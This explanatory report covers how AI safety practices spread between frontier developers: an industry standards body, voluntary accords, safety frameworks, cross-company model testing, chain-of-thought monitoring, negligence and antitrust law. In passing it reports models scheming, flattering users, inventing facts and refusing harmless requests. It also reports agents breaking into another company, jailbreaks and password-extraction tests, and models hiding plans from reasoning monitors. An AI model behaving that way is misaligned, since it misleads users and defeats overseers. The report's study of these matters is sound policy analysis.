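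Companies had a practical reason to like the idea, because they can plan around a 30-day review even if it is slow. A few weeks earlier, a US export-control order had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI welcomed the proposal within a day or so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed with its direction but had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates aviation.

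### From federal backing to an industry-only body

Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of 2026 with support from Washington, but that support didn't come. A draft White House executive order failed to win enough backing inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

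They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan says it is meant to set standards for pre-release tests and incident reporting, and to certify outside auditors. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) adds that the Authority would turn the companies' public safety promises into practical benchmarks and help developers test their models. The companies hadn't decided whether it should also test models itself. They had approached at least two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about leading it.

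Almost all of this comes from one news organisation's unnamed sources. OpenAI has confirmed that the companies are working together, but not the details. At least one AI news aggregator has described the Authority as already launched, apparently by mistake, since no reliable outlet had reported a launch by 4 December 2026. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and became chair of Google DeepMind, saying he would devote more time to policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

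In the July version, voluntary testing was a first step towards a legal requirement. The September version has no federal backing, so testing would stay voluntary unless Congress or the White House later makes it mandatory. The companies can still set up a good laboratory and write good standards, but FINRA's standards matter mostly because a broker that ignores them can lose its business.

### What governments contribute

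Government institutes do some of the same work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models, though ETV Bharat reports concern within the industry that it lacks the expertise and money to examine the most complex ones. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute offers to help developers work out best practices that could later become formal standards, and makes clear that it doesn't want to impose requirements. In late November the British government promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

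An institute like this has no product to sell and can see several companies' unreleased models, so it may notice that one developer has solved a problem that another still has. It can't share the solution without permission, but it can tell the second developer that the problem is solvable, or write a general version into its guidance. The US administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed another channel, an information sharing and analysis centre for AI that would pass warnings to power companies, hospitals and other essential services. Those organisations use AI models and may be harmed when one fails, but they can't join an industry body for developers.

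In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and on 3 December the administration announced its deadlines. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will therefore probably choose their auditors before the Standards Authority exists to certify any. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the auditors could face the same pressure as the New York garages that passed too many cars.

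Another voluntary agreement, the Paris call for AI safety and security of November 2026, deals more directly with sharing. Its signatories promised early warnings of serious incidents and a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Google and Meta hadn't when Canada announced that it had joined.

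| | Who takes part | How it could spread practices | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six US companies | Confidential warnings and public briefs | None announced |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Common tests, incident standards, certified auditors | Not yet decided |
| White House accord | SpaceX (which includes xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic | Minimum internal controls and outside audits | None in law |
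| UK AI Security Institute | Developers that choose to cooperate | Tests of models, published advice | None |
| Paris call | Several governments and ten AI companies at first | Early warnings and comparable risk assessments | Unclear |

A developer could end up with five slightly different definitions of a serious incident. The Forum has said it wants to make the various reporting systems compatible. This would be useful because engineers who have to fill in the same form five times will start to leave things out.

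### Incumbents writing the rules

In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he objects to who writes them, who gets to take part and whose interests they serve. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has made a similar complaint, comparing the combination of regulation and an antitrust exemption to digging a moat.

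Rules can favor large companies even if nobody intends them to. Suppose that preparing a model for the Authority's tests costs $10 million. A developer with $20 billion in yearly sales would spend 0.05 percent of its sales on this, while a challenger with $200 million would spend 5 percent. The companies that help to write the tests will also know months in advance what to prepare for. They could also choose tests that suit the way they work, for example by requiring a kind of monitoring that is only possible for a company that runs its models on its own servers.

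Hassabis's original proposal partly addresses this. It exempts models below the frontier, so most start-ups and university projects would be exempt. It also gives independent experts a majority on the board, with seats for people from open-source AI. But the exemption ends just when a challenger becomes good enough to take customers from the leaders, and it is unclear whether the independent majority remains after the move to an industry-only body.

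Gomez has commercial interests of his own, since Cohere competes with the three companies in selling models. But Cohere signed the Paris call, which includes independent tests and common standards, and this suggests that he meant what he said about accepting guardrails. The Authority could best answer him by letting smaller developers vote on the tests, charging fees in proportion to sales, and publishing its reasons for each requirement so that outsiders could see whether it served safety or only the founders. If the founders refused all of these steps, his suspicion would look much more reasonable.

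### Leaving safety to each company

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argues that each company should make sure its own products are safe. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia similarly calls AI safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves. This view has some merit, because a company knows its own systems better than any committee does, and if all companies follow the same standard, they will all miss whatever it leaves out.

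It works best for failures that hurt the company's own customers, because those customers can leave. It is much less effective for harm to people who never chose the product, or for attacks that one company has seen and others soon will, because even skilled engineers can't fix a jailbreak they haven't heard of.

Meta's conduct suggests that it partly agrees. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have all signed the sharing agreement, and it signed the White House accord. It seems to think that rivals may warn each other but shouldn't impose binding rules on each other. This position is coherent and would leave the Forum intact, but it would rule out most of what the Standards Authority wants to do.

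### Standards without penalties

The chemical makers' Responsible Care programme showed the risk of letting members keep a label whether or not they do the work. The Forum doesn't give out a safety label in this way, but the Authority might. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the Paris call contained what was needed but would never work without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary standards hadn't worked before.

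A certificate can influence a company only as much as the company values it. Suppose a model fails the Authority's tests, and fixing it would take two months and cost the developer $500 million in lost sales. If the certificate would bring in only $100 million in business from cautious customers, the developer will release the model anyway. If failing meant losing access to an American market worth $20 billion a year, it would wait. Hassabis's July plan would eventually have made access to that market depend on passing the tests, whereas under the industry-only plan a developer that fails loses only the certificate and the business it brings.

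Private penalties could narrow the gap. Insurers could charge more to insure a model without a certificate, and governments could refuse to buy one. The Authority could also publish the names of companies that failed, which costs little and is hard to ignore. But its founders would have to agree to these penalties in advance, knowing they might be the first to face them.

The lack of penalties matters less for the Forum's exchange of warnings, because a company that receives a working jailbreak for its own model usually wants to fix it. Penalties matter more when a practice is expensive and mostly protects outsiders. The chemical industry's record suggests that goodwill alone won't get companies to adopt such practices.

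### Developers outside the club

All six Forum members are American. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu are getting close to the frontier, and Hassabis would apply his tests to frontier-class models from any country. But he doesn't explain how an American body would get a Chinese company to submit a model. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* also questions why China would take notice of it. A ban on untested models could keep a company's paid service out of the United States, but it would do little about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hassabis told Axios that such models could have dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months.

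Some Chinese developers also disagree with the whole approach. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from giving many people access rather than from technical barriers, according to TechCentral. Access does help defenders, who can examine and repair a model they have, but attackers can use the same model with its safeguards removed.

Sharing warnings about copying makes it even harder to admit Chinese companies to the Forum's exchange, because members can't easily talk to the companies they suspect of copying their models about which accounts are doing it. It would be sensible to have more than one channel, so that members could keep suspected attackers and working jailbreaks to themselves while sharing test methods and incident procedures much more widely. Bucknall and colleagues found agreed procedures to be among the safer subjects, even for hostile governments.

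Exempting small developers from testing saves them money, but they also miss the warnings, and a start-up with three safety engineers probably needs a list of known jailbreaks more than Google does. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier developers. That order makes sense if the aim is to cover the most powerful models first, but it leaves the smallest companies until last. The Forum may never want to send them the most sensitive items, because every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. It could still send them fixes, such as examples for training a classifier, without fully describing the attack.

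## How do safety practices spread between AI companies without an industry body?

A developer outside the Frontier Model Forum can still read a rival's safety framework, run a test the rival has released, or hire someone who helped write either. Borrowing from a framework is the easiest of these to trace, because companies publish dated versions.

### From one framework to twelve

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed with a trial version in December, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. A few days later, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI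 Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu in China. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

The first three frameworks all tie safeguards to the results of dangerous-capability tests, and the thresholds that trigger those safeguards look similar across companies. Anthropic's lower threshold for biological and similar weapons is met when a model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's threshold concerns novices with basic relevant training, Microsoft's concerns people with moderate skill, and that of the Emirati company G42 concerns people who know only introductory biology.

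That much agreement is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't prove that anyone copied Anthropic. METR's *Published company policies* mentions that METR offers to advise developers and has written sample frameworks, so some of the similarity may come from a shared adviser.

METR counted how many of the 12 frameworks contain each of nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
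| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Some form of accountability, such as outside oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for the model's weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out the model's full abilities | 7 |

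Companies that adopted safety frameworks later often kept the format but changed the contents. Cohere's framework focuses more on malware and unlawful discrimination than on catastrophes, and has no capability thresholds. Magic, a small coding company, and xAI rely more than the others on benchmark scores. Google added thresholds for manipulation and for models that work against their developers.

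The baseline for measuring risk also changes from company to company, though less visibly. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, while Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which suggests a comparison with whatever else an attacker could use. Suppose a novice has a 10 percent chance of success with existing models, and each developer allows its new model to add 2 points to the current chance. After five releases the chance would be 20 percent, though no developer would have broken its rule. If the baseline were fixed at 10 percent, the second release would exceed the limit.

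### How much is left to copy

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same 12 companies on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8. The median was 18. They also worked out what a company would score if it took the best existing commitment on every criterion. With $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$ (the weights add up to 1) and $x_{jk}$ for company $j$'s score on it, this "peer ceiling" is

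$$\sum_k w_k \max_j x_{jk}$$

and comes to 54 percent. So a typical company could triple its score without inventing anything.

The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. The ceiling is 75 percent and the median 20 percent, compared with 39 and 17 percent for analysing risks. This counts against the explanation that practices spread slowly because they are hard to learn. Analysing the risks of a new kind of model takes research that nobody has finished, but a company doesn't need a rival's secrets to appoint an executive in charge of risk. Only Anthropic describes such a post in any detail, and the median score on that criterion is zero. Other companies are probably reluctant because an executive who can object to a release would limit their freedom somewhat.

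The scores measure what companies promise and are only weak evidence of what they do. Stelling and colleagues also had to use judgment in scoring, and nobody knows whether one company could carry out all the best commitments at once. The low scores also partly reflect the standard used for comparison, since airlines have had decades to write their rules.

### Imitation, promises or law?

No law required the first three frameworks, so imitation under some public pressure is a reasonable explanation for them. The British government asked leading developers for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

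Imitation explains the next wave of frameworks less well. More than half of the 12 companies announced theirs in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and the Seoul signatories had promised to publish by a summit in Paris that February. Companies that had ignored Anthropic's example for over a year met a deadline they had accepted in front of governments. But those that missed it faced no penalty, and such promises seem to work best when they are easy to keep. The same report cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, in which companies did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing their models' weights.

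By 2026, laws were playing a larger part in spreading safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds or properly independent audits. Company frameworks had themselves informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Anthropic's idea thus reached some rivals through legislators, who could make it mandatory.

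Anyone copying a framework also has to keep track of its revisions. METR's archive lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, and some companies have committed to less in later versions than in earlier ones.

### Testing a rival's models

Rivals can learn from a developer's framework what it intends to test. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went further and ran their in-house tests on each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI (2025) describes its tests of Anthropic's. The two companies published their reports on the same day in August.

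OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models through the ordinary developer API, and each switched off some of its external filters for the other. They tested only released models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic did much of its testing with an auditing agent, a version of Claude that plays the user and makes up the setting. Given 250 short starting instructions, the agent produced about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. Another copy of Claude scored them, in most cases without being told which model was being tested. OpenAI relied more on fixed tests. In one, the user tried to trick the model into revealing a password it was supposed to keep secret.

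| Behavior | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
| Flattering users or agreeing with delusions | Anthropic | A problem to some degree for every model except o3 |
| Refusing harmless requests | Anthropic | About 4% of conversations for o3, under 1% for Claude Sonnet 4 |
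| Putting the operator's instructions before the user's | OpenAI | Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Inventing facts | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less and made up more |
| Scheming, or deceiving people to reach a goal | OpenAI | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

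The tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models don't give a reliable ranking of those models. Some of OpenAI's trick questions came from people who had been looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, so Claude may have weaknesses that nobody looked for. Anthropic couldn't use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. Both companies made their scenarios difficult on purpose, and neither measured how often real users encounter such situations.

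The exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic produced ideas for tests and some outside confirmation, but neither report describes one company adopting a safeguard from the other. OpenAI valued the unusual scenarios, such as those in which a model might leak evidence of wrongdoing to the press, but said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched what it was already working on. Anthropic said the exercise had improved its tools. OpenAI pointed to GPT-5 as better on several of the tested behaviors, but it launched GPT-5 only about a month after the tests, so most of that improvement must have had other causes.

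According to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access shortly after the tests, alleging that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude's data to compete. Researchers at both companies still hoped to repeat the tests.

It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic have a successor agreement. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that they had come close to one. According to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, lawyers were working on a binding contract early in the year, but a person familiar with the talks didn't know whether the companies had finalized it before July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the talks as still under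 way. Both companies declined to comment. However, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in September it had been working directly with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks.

Under the reported terms, each company could test the other's commercial models but keep none of the data. The ban on keeping data addresses the worry about copying. But because the terms cover only commercial models, testing would start after customers had the model, too late to stop a bad release.

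Elon Musk wants rival AI companies to test each other's models before release. In July 2026 he suggested that the heads of leading companies at least hold a call about safety every few weeks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). By September he was proposing that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies test each other's models, though he said that his rivals hadn't agreed (La Tercera, *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*). A competitor would be biased towards finding faults, because it gains if its rival's release is late. This would make it search thoroughly, but somebody neutral would have to decide which of the faults it reported were real.

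### Tools, staff and shared evaluators

Once a company releases a safety tool, its rivals can use it without anyone's permission. In October 2025, Anthropic publicly released a version of its auditing method, called Petri. The user writes a short instruction, such as "see whether the model will hide a mistake from its manager". An auditor model then acts out the scene with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript. Developers who adopt Petri save time, because it does in minutes what might take a researcher days of writing scenarios.

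When Anthropic released Petri, it named the UK's AI Security Institute and young researchers on training programs among the early users, which shows that outsiders could get it working. Regular use by a competing developer would be stronger evidence that the practice spreads between companies. Adopters also take on Anthropic's idea of what counts as bad behavior, because it is in the judge model's instructions. They may not get quite the same auditor model, however. In the exercise with OpenAI, the auditor was a version of Claude built to be helpful without the usual refusals, whereas a public model may refuse to play a criminal.

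Employees who change companies bring knowledge that shared tools leave out, such as which safeguards their old company tried and dropped. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, joined Anthropic in 2024. California courts generally won't enforce a contract that bars someone from working for a competitor, though departing employees must still keep trade secrets. Such moves probably explain some of the resemblance between the two companies' methods, but this is hard to prove because companies don't publish what new hires tell their colleagues.

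Outside evaluators work with several companies, so they can pass on hints about what works elsewhere, as Britain's AI Security Institute can. METR's *Featured Research* lists tests in partnership with OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and with Anthropic on Claude Opus 5.5 that September. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the US government's testing center has had early access to models from all five leading American developers since May 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI gave METR and three other organisations much deeper access, which can include source code, training data and monitoring systems.

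Anthropic and OpenAI feared that embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals, according to a Reuters report carried in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The measures under discussion in October included having company staff watch evaluators at work and banning anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent much of the exchange of safety practices. Published reports could make up for some of the loss if evaluators are free to describe good practices as well as faults. At least one existing contract bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones.

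### Norms that outsiders can check

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can scan this text for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and several other organisations published a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warning that this kind of monitoring could easily stop working. If training penalises a model for writing down a bad plan, the model may learn to leave the plan out and follow it anyway. Future models might also reason in a form that people can't read.

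The paper recommended that developers measure how well a monitor can catch misbehavior by reading a model's written reasoning, publish the results when they release the model, and consider them when deciding how to train and deploy it. This is a norm, a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to think less of those who don't. A company that rejects training methods that make reasoning harder to read may fall behind a competitor that uses them.

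OpenAI followed part of the advice in December 2025 by publishing a set of tests for monitorability, and METR's agreement with OpenAI covers monitoring of its largest reinforcement-learning run. Other companies have shown interest in the subject in research papers. None of this shows that a developer has turned down a better-performing method to keep its model's reasoning readable, which is when following the norm would require a sacrifice. Rivals also can't easily check whether a developer has done this. In the 2025 exchange, OpenAI could quote passages of Claude's reasoning, but Anthropic couldn't use the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

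The Dumfries House Principles are a much looser norm. King Charles III launched them at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026, after meeting technology companies at Dumfries House in Scotland that September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, helped the companies agree on the text (LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King*). Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia were among those involved, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). The foundation says the aim isn't to prescribe a system of regulation. No company has formally signed the ten principles, which have no enforcement or reporting requirement, according to Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026).

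One principle is that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and every developer would say that its models already are. If a company releases a model without measuring whether anyone can monitor its reasoning, a critic can point to the missing number and to the paper that recommended measuring this, but would struggle to show that the company had violated "transparent by design". A few of the principles are more specific. One is that people must make the decisions to kill, convict, or deny someone care or liberty, and another is that red lines on bioweapons and self-replicating AI need international agreement.

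The King hopes that the relationships formed during the drafting will help put the principles into practice, and personal contacts mattered among the steel mills. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, also wants a global AI agreement by the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, which could turn a few of the red lines into firmer commitments. Until then, the White House accord, though also voluntary, places more demands on its signatories because it sets deadlines. CNA reports that an independent board committee at each company should meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

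### When a practice becomes a duty

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A provider can show that it meets them by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. Among other things, the framework must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so that the developer always has a further level to watch for.

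California's law, SB 53, leaves more to the company. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing its own approach and comply with it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in yearly sales takes in about every 26 minutes. Stelling and colleagues also point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. But the California rule has an advantage for spreading practices, because rivals can read a published framework. They can learn from one filed in Brussels only if the company also publishes it or the AI Office passes on the lesson. A company that operates in several places must satisfy the rules in each, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS, finds that US states and foreign governments still disagree on key definitions.

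Courts can create a duty even where no statute mentions the practice. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios. Other crews nearby had heard the forecast and taken shelter. Only one tug company supplied radios as a rule, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an industry's usual practice is often a fair guide to reasonable care, but that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device, so courts must decide what care requires.

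In a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand compared the cost of a precaution, $B$, with the harm it would be expected to prevent. With $\Delta p$ for the fall in the chance of an accident and $H$ for the harm to others, leaving the precaution out is negligent if

$$B < \Delta p \, H$$

Suppose a monitoring routine would cut the yearly chance of $5 billion of harm by 1 percentage point, so the right-hand side is $50 million a year. A developer that had to invent the routine would spend $60 million a year on it, more than the law would ask by this test. Then a rival publishes the design, and the cost falls to $20 million. The developer is now negligent if it does nothing, although its model is no more dangerous than before. (Real courts rarely have such neat figures, and they have yet to settle how negligence law applies to frontier developers.)

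Publishing a safety practice can benefit a company because its rivals must match it or risk a lawsuit. If they do adopt the practice, the company may also find it easier to defend itself in court, since it will be following the industry norm.

The same law can make a company's lawyers nervous about publishing safeguards. A published safeguard proves that the company knew about the danger and could do something about it. If the company later drops the safeguard to save money, the victim of an accident can quote the paper in court. If all developers stay silent, it's harder for anyone to show that a better method existed. In US federal courts, victims generally can't use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence. This rule protects a company that publishes a fix for that accident, but it doesn't cover what the company wrote beforehand. Late in 2026 California sued OpenAI over what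 the state's attorney general calls 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Whatever the court decides, other companies may become warier of writing incident reports.

California's SB 53 gives companies another reason to be vague, because it makes precise commitments riskier. Suppose one company promises not to release a model until its safeguards stop 95 percent of test attacks, and another promises "appropriate" safeguards. If both release models that stop 94 percent, only the first has clearly broken its promise. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, though most of that wording is older than the law. The European code reduces the problem by requiring measurable levels from every signatory, so a company gains less by being vaguer than the others.

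## Does competition law allow rivals to cooperate on safety?

US competition law lets rivals warn each other about a jailbreak. An agreement between them to develop AI more slowly could be an illegal cartel, even if everyone who signs it is sincerely worried about safety. Most sharing of safety practices is much more like the warning than the agreement to slow down.

### How US courts judge an agreement

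Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little. For example, a baker who promises all her bread to one shop can't sell it to another. The Supreme Court therefore reads the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. The section also applies only to agreements, so OpenAI may delay a model on its own, and Anthropic may then decide to do the same. The same two delays can be a conspiracy if the companies' chief executives agree on them by phone.

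Some agreements are automatically illegal, or illegal "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. A plaintiff only has to prove that such an agreement existed, and the court won't consider arguments about its benefits.

Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, perhaps by letting them offer a product that none of them could offer alone. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

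Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, points out that the choice of test often decides the case. Private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their loss. If an unlawful delay cost customers $200 million, the companies would owe $600 million, and a court could make any one of them pay all of it. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges against the clearest cartels. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to worry about even a small legal risk.

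### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic tells Google about a prompt that gets past both companies' classifiers. A court would apply the rule of reason, and the companies could easily defend the warning because it improves both products and each company still decides alone how to fix the flaw, what to charge and when to release its next model. The conversation could cause legal trouble if the Google engineer replies that the fix will arrive with a cheaper model on 12 March, because Anthropic would then know a rival's pricing and release plans. The engineers can avoid this by sharing the prompt without mentioning prices or release dates.

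A common test is usually lawful too, because buyers benefit from results they can compare. The main danger is that companies will write a test to keep a competitor out. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a US fire-safety association was to vote on allowing plastic tubing around wires in its electrical code. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld a judgment against Allied Tube, the largest US maker of the steel tubing.

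Companies can also run a legal risk by jointly punishing those that fail a test. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer sued, alleging that a gas association had refused to approve its burner and that its member companies wouldn't supply gas for unapproved burners. The Supreme Court let the lawsuit go ahead. The planned Standards Authority could probably certify models without much legal risk if its tests were fair. But Google also rents out computing power, and if it agreed with the other founders not to rent to uncertified developers, it would be in much the same position as the gas companies.

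The third case is a release threshold. Suppose three developers agree not to release any model that scores above 60 percent on a biology test unless its safeguards stop 95 percent of attacks. They could call this a quality standard that gives buyers more confidence in AI. A customer who wanted the model could argue that three competitors had agreed to keep it off the market. Either side might win under the rule of reason, and a court might instead treat the agreement as automatically illegal. The developers would run much less risk if they shared the test and each chose its own threshold, as they already do in their safety frameworks.

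Finally, suppose the three agree to limit the computing power they use for training over the next year. This looks like an agreement to restrict output, and Holland & Knight doubt that any safety justification would save an agreement whose only purpose was to restrict production. The companies could argue that they were limiting research rather than sales of a finished product, but few lawyers would want to rely on that argument. Holland & Knight think a court would see a joint investment in safety research very differently if each company still set its own timetable. That holds as long as the companies have no unwritten understanding that none of them will go faster than the rest.

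It can be hard to tell a warning between rivals from an agreement to slow down. Some developers have given powerful models to a few trusted partners before a general release, partly to make the models harder to misuse or copy. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that a limited release gives little protection if a rival releases a comparable model to everyone, since a copier needs access to only one of them. But if the rivals coordinated their limited releases, they might be restricting output.

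### Why safety is not an excuse

The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. Without deciding whether this was true, the Supreme Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, so companies can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

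The Court was similarly strict in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). Lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court held that the boycott was automatically illegal, even though higher fees might have led to better representation.

The usual argument for a joint slowdown in AI is that competition makes developers reckless. The Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument from engineers in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). Suppose a six-month delay would cost customers $400 million and prevent an expected $5 billion of harm to people who don't use the product. The delay would be justified under Judge Hand's negligence formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. But an antitrust court probably wouldn't count the $5 billion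 at all, because preventing that harm doesn't help competition.

Companies can still cite safety as a benefit if it makes a product better for buyers. For example, a hospital can choose between two models more easily if it can compare how often they invent facts, and that helps competition. The 1978 decision therefore lets companies defend a shared test by pointing to its value for customers.

### Two agreements that held back cleaner cars

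Courts also have reason to be suspicious when competitors say they are cooperating for the public's benefit. In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over smog-reducing equipment. The car makers had agreed in the 1950s to share their patents on this equipment without royalties, but the government alleged that they had also agreed to install it only on a common date and not to compete in publicizing it.

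One device returned fumes from the crankcase to the engine instead of letting them escape. According to the complaint, the companies agreed in 1961 to wait until the 1963 models to install it outside California, although they could have installed it a year earlier and some were willing to. They settled in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so the allegations never went to trial. The settlement prohibited them from conspiring to hold back the technology and required them to license the patents to others for free.

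The government argued that sharing had removed the incentive to invent, because a company that developed a better device would have had to give it to its rivals and couldn't install it first or boast about it.

The European case involved diesel cars, which can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. Using more of it cleans the exhaust better, but the car needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group discussed tank sizes and refill distances at technical meetings, and reached an understanding not to compete to clean exhaust better than the law required. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. This was the first time the Commission had found a cartel based only on restricting technical development,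 with no price fixing.

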